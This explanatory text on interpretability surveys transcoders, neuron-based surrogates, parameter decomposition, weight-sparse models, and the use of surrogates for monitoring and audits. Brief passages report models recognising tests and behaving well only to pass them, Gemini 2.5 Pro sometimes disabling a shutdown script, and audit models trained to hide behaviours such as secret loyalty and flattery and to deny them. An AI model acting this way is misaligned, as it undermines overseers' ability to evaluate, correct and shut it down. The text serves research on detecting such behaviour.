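Jacobian matching brings a transcoder closer to the network's mechanism, but its features are still new ones learned in training. Researchers can avoid much of this reliance on new features by building the surrogate from the network's own neurons or weights. The surrogate is then hard to make simple, because the network has far too many neurons and weights for anyone to read.

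### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features are. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore asked what transcoders add, and built a replacement model out of neurons for comparison.

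In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they studied, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and outputs

a = σ(g) · u

where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. The output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two cases respond to different input directions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features. For every token they keep the 32 to 128 most active and set the rest to zero. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so this removes about 99% of them.

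On its own, this gave an FVU above 1 in Gemma 3 4B, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The corrected version is the surrogate described earlier, which beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on FVU.

The two scores can rank surrogates differently. Suppose an MLP outputs two independent numbers with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A surrogate that reproduces only the first number has an FVU of 0.1 but loses everything that affects the prediction, while one that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.9 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Real models are less extreme, but if a surrogate is meant to stand in for the model, its error in the predictions matters more than its error in the activations.

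The comparison somewhat favors the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence but compared it with existing transcoders, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the training objective. The correction also changes the original mechanism slightly, since it is equivalent to keeping each neuron's input weights but giving it new output weights.

Transcoders did better on some other tests. With 10 to 100 active units per token, attribution graphs built from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from other transcoders did not. Transcoders also have features for specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best single transcoder feature and the best single neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", and looked at the text that activated each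 one most. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for practically none of the neurons. Yet probes on neurons detected the phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988, so a probe can detect a concept that no single neuron represents.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features are neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a *neuron feature* if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 (0.6 in some analyses) with those of the same neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches aren't accidental. The table gives averages over the second half of each model's layers.

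| Original model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser transcoder) | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (smaller dictionary) | 31.1% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 25% |

In seven of the 13 transcoders tested, neuron features made up more than half of the active features in the later layers. Their share was usually lower in the first half of the layers. Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active far more often than other features.

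Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found copies of these neurons in transcoders, and removing the copies' contribution cut the accuracy of addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. But a transcoder can also improve on individual neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings become active in one layer, and the transcoder combines a few neurons at a time into features that stand for red.

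### Which features reappear after retraining

If a feature reflects something in the network, a second transcoder that starts from different random weights should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. These percentages follow from their counts:

| Dictionary size | Features that reappeared | Share of neuron features that reappeared | Share of other features that reappeared |
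|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

A dictionary 32 times as large has only a little over twice as many reproducible features. One reason is that many of the rest hardly change during training. Their reading directions kept a median similarity of 0.48 with their random starting points, compared with about zero for neuron features. Two transcoders with different starting points were therefore bound to differ.

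These results are for TopK transcoders. With JumpReLU and a dictionary of 262,000 features, about 67,000 features reappeared, and at most 13,000 of them were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the other 54,000 or more. Whether only neuron features are stable therefore depends on the training method.

The starting point of training also affects how many features are neuron features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features' reading directions at those of neurons, 92% of the features still had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start. Even so, about 69% didn't meet the definition of a neuron feature. Training reached the same loss as from a random start, but faster. So two dictionaries can fit a layer equally well even though the features of one lie much closer to neurons, and the size of the residual is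 no help in choosing between them.

### Splitting the weights into parts

A neuron may still do several jobs, and attention has no neurons of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore decompose the weights themselves, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a *rank-one* part, the simplest kind of matrix. It measures how far the input points along one direction, V, and outputs another direction, U, scaled by that amount. The weight matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. The *Delta component*, Δ, is whatever the parts miss, so the parts and Δ always add up to exactly the original weights.

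A separate network then estimates each part's *causal importance*, g, for each token. This is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the part anyone may remove. The modified model multiplies each part by a factor m, with

g ≤ m ≤ 1

A part with an importance of 1 has to stay, while a part with an importance of 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed, and the output should be the same in every case. Training reduces the KL divergence between the original and modified models while keeping the importances as low as possible. Some of the factors are random, and an adversarial optimiser chooses the others by searching for the permitted values that do the most damage.

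The Delta component always has an importance of 0, so it must be dispensable, unlike an error term in a replacement model, which researchers add back because the output would be wrong without it.

Allowing every combination of removals, rather than removing all the unimportant parts at once, exposes parts that cancel each other out. Suppose a weight of 3 is the sum of three parts, 3, 5 and −5. Removing the last two together changes nothing, so they look irrelevant, but removing only the −5 turns the weight into 8. The stricter rule therefore counts both parts as important, which discourages such pairs during training. The rule also discourages memorisation. Without it, a decomposition could have one part for every training text and use only that part on that text, even if the parts had no relation to how the network works. If the adversary can switch the other parts back on, they make the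 output wrong.

### What 205 parts can reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were still live after training. On average, 205 of the live parts (2.1%) had an importance above zero at each token position.

The original model's loss is 2.71. The loss after decomposition depends on which parts remain:

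| Parts that remain (without Delta) | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random factors between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% shows that the Delta component contains little that is needed for the model's performance, but a surrogate that uses every part does not simplify the model. The figure for the 205 parts is 11.8%. Still, this surrogate replaces the attention and MLP weights of the whole model, whereas the GPT-4 SAE that recovered 10% replaced the activations at only one layer.

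The surrogate can't run by itself, either, because the transformer that estimates importance reads the original model's activations at all layers and at both earlier and later tokens. A researcher can use its estimates to see which parts are necessary, but they give no readable reason why.

### What the adversary can still break

The decomposition withstands a short adversarial search but not a long one. In the test described earlier, the long search raised the KL divergence from 0.83 to 40, while a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. So a long enough search finds "unimportant" parts whose removal makes the predictions far worse than guessing uniformly at random.

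Some weakness of this kind may be unavoidable. About 9,770 live parts are supposedly unimportant at a typical position. Suppose each shifts the same output by 0.01, up or down at random. Together they shift it by only about 1, because most of the shifts cancel. An adversary that keeps only the parts pushing upwards shifts it by about 49. We wouldn't normally say that the model uses those parts to compute its answer, but an explanation would have to include them to be completely robust.

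Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which removals a researcher might want to make, and on which inputs. They don't know how robust a decomposition must be before its explanations of single inputs together explain the model, but they think theirs should be more robust than it is.

### Compared with transcoders

The decomposition outperformed transcoders partly because it was trained to match the model's output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations. When all methods were trained on the output, this lead disappeared. Transcoders with 16 active features per layer then raised the loss by about 0.23 in the test with clean inputs, compared with about 0.42 for the decomposition. The decomposition's remaining advantage was that its loss varied little across replacement tests.

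Larger transcoders also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. In a per-layer transcoder with a dictionary of 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one counterpart in a dictionary of 32,000. When the decomposition had eight times as many parts available, 2.7% of its original parts had more than one counterpart, and the number of parts it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

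To test whether repeated runs find the same parts, Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with the most similar one from a run with a different random start. The average similarity was 0.52 for the reading directions and 0.48 for the writing directions, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoder features trained in the usual way. Transcoders trained on the output scored only 0.44, so the training objective probably explains much of the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, in which case agreement between runs would be a poor test. Still, the low agreement makes it harder to call any one part "the" mechanism.

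Unlike transcoders, the method also explains some of what attention does. Attention uses several heads in parallel, which researchers usually study one at a time. In the second layer of this model, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights together direct several heads towards recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing the query part sharply reduced attention to those tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect.

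Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing the model by changing the output of a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, so that the model would complete any emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning affected unrelated text more than the edit did. The researchers chose this edit because few parts seemed to be involved, so most other edits would probably be harder.

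### Training a network that has few weights

The previous two methods start from a finished network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained new language models on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity guarantees sparse interactions, without the stray connections that arise when concepts share neurons.

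To measure how much this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model with the same pretraining loss. The ratio was similar at other target losses.

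One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines the closing mark.

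The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple. Each took a researcher about a day to work out.

Gao and colleagues used another of the three to predict a failure that a test on short lists alone could not have revealed. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20 tokens. They therefore expected the model to fail to close long nested lists properly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

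Even a small circuit may misrepresent how the model works. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit ruins performance on its task, but they acknowledge that fixing the rest of the network at its average activations is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated their main results and found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's actual computations. The bracket prediction held in the complete model, so that explanation has support beyond the pruned circuit. Most of the other explanations have not been tested this way.

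Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve the tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

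### Bridges to an existing model

Studying a sparse model trained from scratch does not show how an existing dense model works. To explain a dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse one alongside it and connect the two with *bridges*, one before each attention and MLP step. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

Training rewards accurate translation in both directions and also runs mixtures of the two models. For example, the dense model processes the first few steps, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model finishes. The output should match the dense model's own output. A four-layer model has eight steps, which can be divided between the two models in 256 ways, but training covers only the mixtures that switch once.

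Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one readable number in the sparse model and passing the change to the dense model. In a prompt with a double-quoted string, they set the signal for quotation mark type to its value for single quotes, and the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the model treat a line that began with "return" as if it began with "while", so that it would end in a colon. The probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

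These are two hand-picked tests on a small model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The sparse model's activations also have to correspond to the dense model's at every step, as a per-layer transcoder's do, but the sparse model can still compute them differently between bridges. The bridges therefore bring back the problem that the sparse model was meant to avoid.

### Can anyone explain a single weight?

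A circuit describes what some weights do in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a describable purpose across all the text a model handles. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed 100 short rules, such as "the token is *import* or *from*", and they tested how well each rule predicted where the weight matters.

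Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the other places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, so this rule scores 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens. The limit on tokens excludes the trivial rule "always", which would get a perfect score.

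| Model | Interpretable on the text used to write the rule | Reliably interpretable on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues (Python code) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model by Drori (simple stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model by Drori (simple stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. On new text, the sparse model's percentage of interpretable weights is more than six times the dense model's, whereas in the first column it is less than twice as high. Most of the rules for dense models fitted only the sample.

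Even in the best case, 85% of the surviving weights had no reliable rule. Some hardly affect the loss, so there is little to explain. Others may depend on something the rules can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. A good rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

A neuron's weights can reveal detail that its label omits. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and could be labeled "detects digits", but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

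## How much residual a given use can tolerate

Nearly every readable surrogate leaves something out, so anyone who relies on one has to decide how much error is acceptable. People usually care more about some inputs than others, so the overall error rate is not enough to make that decision.

### From the average to the inputs that matter

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the network on a fraction e of all inputs, and the inputs we care about make up a fraction p. At worst, every disagreement falls among those inputs, so

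error rate among the inputs we care about ≤ e / p

with a maximum of 1. If the loan-scoring network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that agrees with it 97% of the time could be wrong about 3/5, or 60%, of the applicants the network rejects. For a surrogate that disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs, the limits are:

| Share of inputs we care about | Highest possible error rate among them |
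|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 100% |

The bound guarantees nothing about a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. A surrogate could miss the behaviour every time and still agree with the network on 99.99% of inputs. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% on that behaviour would require an overall disagreement of 0.001% or less.

The same reasoning works for the average of any error that is never negative, such as KL divergence or squared error. Dividing the overall average by p gives the highest possible average among the inputs we care about, which is not capped at 1. The reasoning doesn't work for a rise in cross-entropy loss, because the loss can fall on some tokens.

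Errors often cluster, so the error rate in some subsets can be higher than the overall rate e. For example, the handmade circuit for the names task matched GPT-2 small on nearly all prompts but failed to reproduce most of the model's mistakes.

Testing a surrogate on the relevant inputs is much easier than pushing its overall error low enough. If a surrogate makes no mistakes on n random inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the overall disagreement is below 0.001% would therefore take about 300,000 inputs without a single mistake, while showing that the error rate on the rare behaviour is below 10% would take about 30 examples of it, also without a mistake. A bank already has plenty of rejected applications to test on, but someone would have to find or create examples of a behaviour that has never been seen.

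### Four uses

Researchers who use a surrogate to *generate hypotheses* can tolerate a large residual, because they test each idea on the original network. If one idea in five survives, each finding takes about five tests, which may be acceptable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, were training probes to recognise harmful requests. They found that an SAE feature that separated their harmful examples from their harmless ones responded to question marks. They then checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, which was true regardless of the SAE's reconstruction error. A residual does harm here mainly by hiding ideas, as when error nodes dominate a graph and leave nothing to test.

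*Debugging or editing* a network requires more. The surrogate must accurately describe the part being changed and what else the change will affect, but it can leave out nearly everything else. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a case involving Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a *steering vector*, a direction in the activations associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and explained almost nothing about the model as a whole. According to the DeepMind team, the hard part is checking that such a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention.

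*Monitoring* depends on the error rates for harmful and harmless inputs, and harmful inputs are usually rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Even an AUROC of 0.999 may not be enough, because it allows 0.1% of harmless requests to score higher than every harmful one. In that case, catching any harmful request means accepting about ten false alarms for each real one. The variance that a monitor leaves unexplained hardly matters, and a linear probe can be an excellent monitor even though it ignores almost all of the activation.

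*Assurance* that a behaviour is absent is the most demanding use, since the behaviour could be in the residual. Even a small average error doesn't rule this out. Assurance needs a bound on the worst-case error, such as those given by compact proofs, which researchers have so far produced only for toy models, or some other reason to think that the residual cannot produce the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in 2025, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If that is right, surrogates can provide evidence that a behaviour is absent but can't establish it.

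### Rudin's case against approximate explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that some decisions shouldn't depend on approximate surrogates. An explanation that matched the network everywhere could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and if we can't tell which, we can't trust the explanation or the network.

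Anyone who can run the network can find some of the cases where the surrogate disagrees with it by comparing their outputs. But this comparison doesn't show whether the surrogate agrees for the wrong reasons, which Rudin regards as the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history, so the race coefficient may have picked up some of the nonlinearity that the linear model couldn't otherwise represent. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

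The claim that a perfect explanation makes the network redundant holds only if people can read the explanation. The exact trees for ReLU networks match the networks perfectly, but most are far too large to read. The claim also doesn't apply to a local surrogate, which could be perfect for applicants similar to one person and useless for everyone else.

Rudin's alternative is to train a readable model in the first place. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpretable results helped the researchers correct their data. The argument is strong for tabular data with meaningful features, where Rudin makes it most firmly. It is harder to apply to language models, because nobody has a readable substitute of similar ability.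 Even the weight-sparse models, which are only partly readable, need far more compute than ordinary ones.

### Surrogates as idealisations

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin by pointing out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists deliberately put false assumptions, called idealisations, into their models. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another, but it still predicts the pressure of many gases well and helps students understand why a gas pushes back when compressed.

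One can defend LIME in the same way. Its linear model is simple enough to follow, its zero weights mark the features that make little difference, and it highlights the pattern the reader asked about. Understanding comes in degrees, so a surrogate could provide a useful amount of it without matching the network everywhere.

But a false assumption can simplify a model without being an idealisation. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, for example at high pressure, and how to correct it. People who read a LIME explanation often don't know how far it extends, because nobody has told them the bandwidth. And a surrogate that relies on the wrong one of two correlated features can be simple and accurate but show a pattern that isn't in the network. Sullivan therefore tries to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations instead of defending every surrogate.

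Some philosophers also think that the false parts of an idealised model are merely convenient, and that only the true parts add understanding. Even on this stricter view, a surrogate can be useful if it is right about what the reader relies on. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would have helped needs a surrogate with the right slope for income, but it doesn't have to match how the network treats people in other circumstances.

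### Full understanding or useful results?

Another response to the residual is to keep shrinking it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. It gives two main reasons:

- Some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the outside, such as whether a model is behaving well or only pretending to. Studying behaviour is like debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, while understanding the mechanism is like using a proper debugger.
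- Future systems will probably differ from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

The essay also argues that researchers can measure progress without a precise definition of full understanding. For instance, they can replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations of its features and measure how much the model's performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but scores on those have improved. The 2022 circuit for the names task contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Circuits in weight-sparse models explain roughly comparable behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although these are new models built to be readable.

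One commenter on the essay thinks the goal is unattainable because a large model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter allows that good approximate arguments might be more reliable than current methods, but asks why anyone should then call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic.

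The Google DeepMind team has become more pragmatic. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and now thinks it measured progress badly. A perfect reconstruction would be valuable, but the team couldn't say what a smaller but nonzero error would allow anyone to do. It therefore proposes judging all interpretability methods, including the ambitious ones, by their results on *proxy tasks*, which are concrete problems chosen because success on them would show progress towards a larger goal.

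*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends trying simple methods first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they did not need a surrogate.

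A proxy task can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and would score well on a test made of those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false discoveries if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty. A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that the most important discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use, and that Newton or Darwin could not have planned theirs around one. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

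Much of the disagreement arises because people have different uses in mind. Pragmatic approaches have succeeded at finding hypotheses, debugging and monitoring, where people can check the result on the network itself. The case for full understanding is strongest for assurance, where people can't check every input. A team that needs a monitor next month has little reason to wait for complete reverse engineering, but a good monitor can't replace it for determining whether a model has a hidden goal.

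### Results on probing tasks

Judging surrogates by their usefulness means comparing them with the best alternative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE features with five kinds of probe on the original activations of Gemma 2 9B, across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. SAE features are supposed to match real concepts, so probes built from them might learn from fewer examples and pick up fewer coincidental patterns.

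To avoid choosing winners with hindsight, the researchers imagined someone who tries every method on validation data, then uses the best one on new data. With plenty of training data, this person would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse results on average than without the SAE. SAE probes also didn't help overall when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

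They often did worse than ordinary probes when the inputs changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after translation into French. Someone who had read the feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected this.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers let SAE probes use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

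Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, but any improvement in probing was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith and colleagues found one reason why. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, then tested them on different datasets with new *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, which lacks only the residual. The table shows how much losing the residual lowered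 the AUROC.

| SAE | Familiar kinds of request | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Public SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same, with further training on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the public SAE, dropping the residual hurt performance about 27 times as much on new requests as on familiar ones. A test on familiar data alone would have suggested that the residual contained almost nothing relevant to harm. A monitor has to handle people who invent new tricks, so the relevant results are those on new requests, in the second column.

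SAEs may still be useful despite these results. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature whose classifications differed from many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and were often right where they differed. A vote among three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 CoLA sentences. Once the researchers knew to look, they made the same discovery with ordinary probes. Smith and colleagues point out that their own comparison understates the value of SAEs, because they had used SAE features to clean the data on which the ordinary probes did so well.

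### Results of audits

An *audit* here is a test in which researchers train a model to hide something and an investigator tries to find it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret word, to follow a coded instruction or to act on the user's gender while denying that they knew it. A second language model had to guess each secret. Giving it the trained model's most distinctive SAE features consistently improved its guesses, so a surrogate helped despite a substantial residual. The *logit lens*, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words, also helped. But the best methods, which included starting the trained model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and letting it continue, needed no access to its activations.

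*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model in 16 separate attempts with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

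| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. Success stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model.

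Some obstacles would remain even with a more faithful surrogate. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the investigation, because the investigator rarely used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

The audits also show how far such methods are from assurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls to

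(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

That is useful to know, but it is far from enough to show that the behaviour is absent. It also depends on the assumption that a real hidden behaviour would be as easy to find as one researchers had planted.

### What a study should report

Because tolerance depends on use, a study can't know in advance whether its surrogate will be good enough for every reader. It can give readers what they need to decide. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report:

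- the questions the surrogate should answer, the kinds of surrogate they considered and how they measured error
- the residual risk
- whether other surrogates fit equally well, and if so, the whole set rather than one of them
- the uncertainty, including how much the result changes with different data, random starting points or choices of method
- results for null models
- the scope of the claim: whether it describes behaviour, predicts it, or says something about causes or mechanisms.

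Random weights are one possible null model. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, reset the weights of a single block, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained copy of the network. Each rules out a different alternative explanation, and several take no more computation than running the network once.

The recommendations don't stop anyone from choosing questions that favour their own surrogate, but they make the choice visible. Asking fewer questions doesn't help single out one surrogate either. If several surrogates answer every question perfectly, removing questions can't rule any of them out and may let others qualify. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, and studies of how well people understand an explanation.

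For a tree that imitates the loan-scoring network, a report might look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Questions | Does the network approve or reject each of 2,000 recent applications? |
| Surrogates and error | Trees of depth five or less; share of decisions that differ |
| Residual | 3% of all applications; 40% of the 100 that the network rejects |
| Uncertainty (95% intervals) | 2.3% to 3.8% of all applications; 31% to 50% of rejected ones |
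| Other surrogates | Of 20 trees fitted to resampled data, 12 split first on income and 8 on debt |
| Null model | A tree fitted to shuffled decisions approves everyone and differs on 5% |
| Scope | Decisions on similar applications, not the network's internal steps |

This tree approves 1,920 of the applications and the network approves 1,900, so a bank could use the tree to forecast how many loans it will make. But the tree approves 40 of the 100 applicants the network turns down, so the bank could not use it to explain those 40 rejections.
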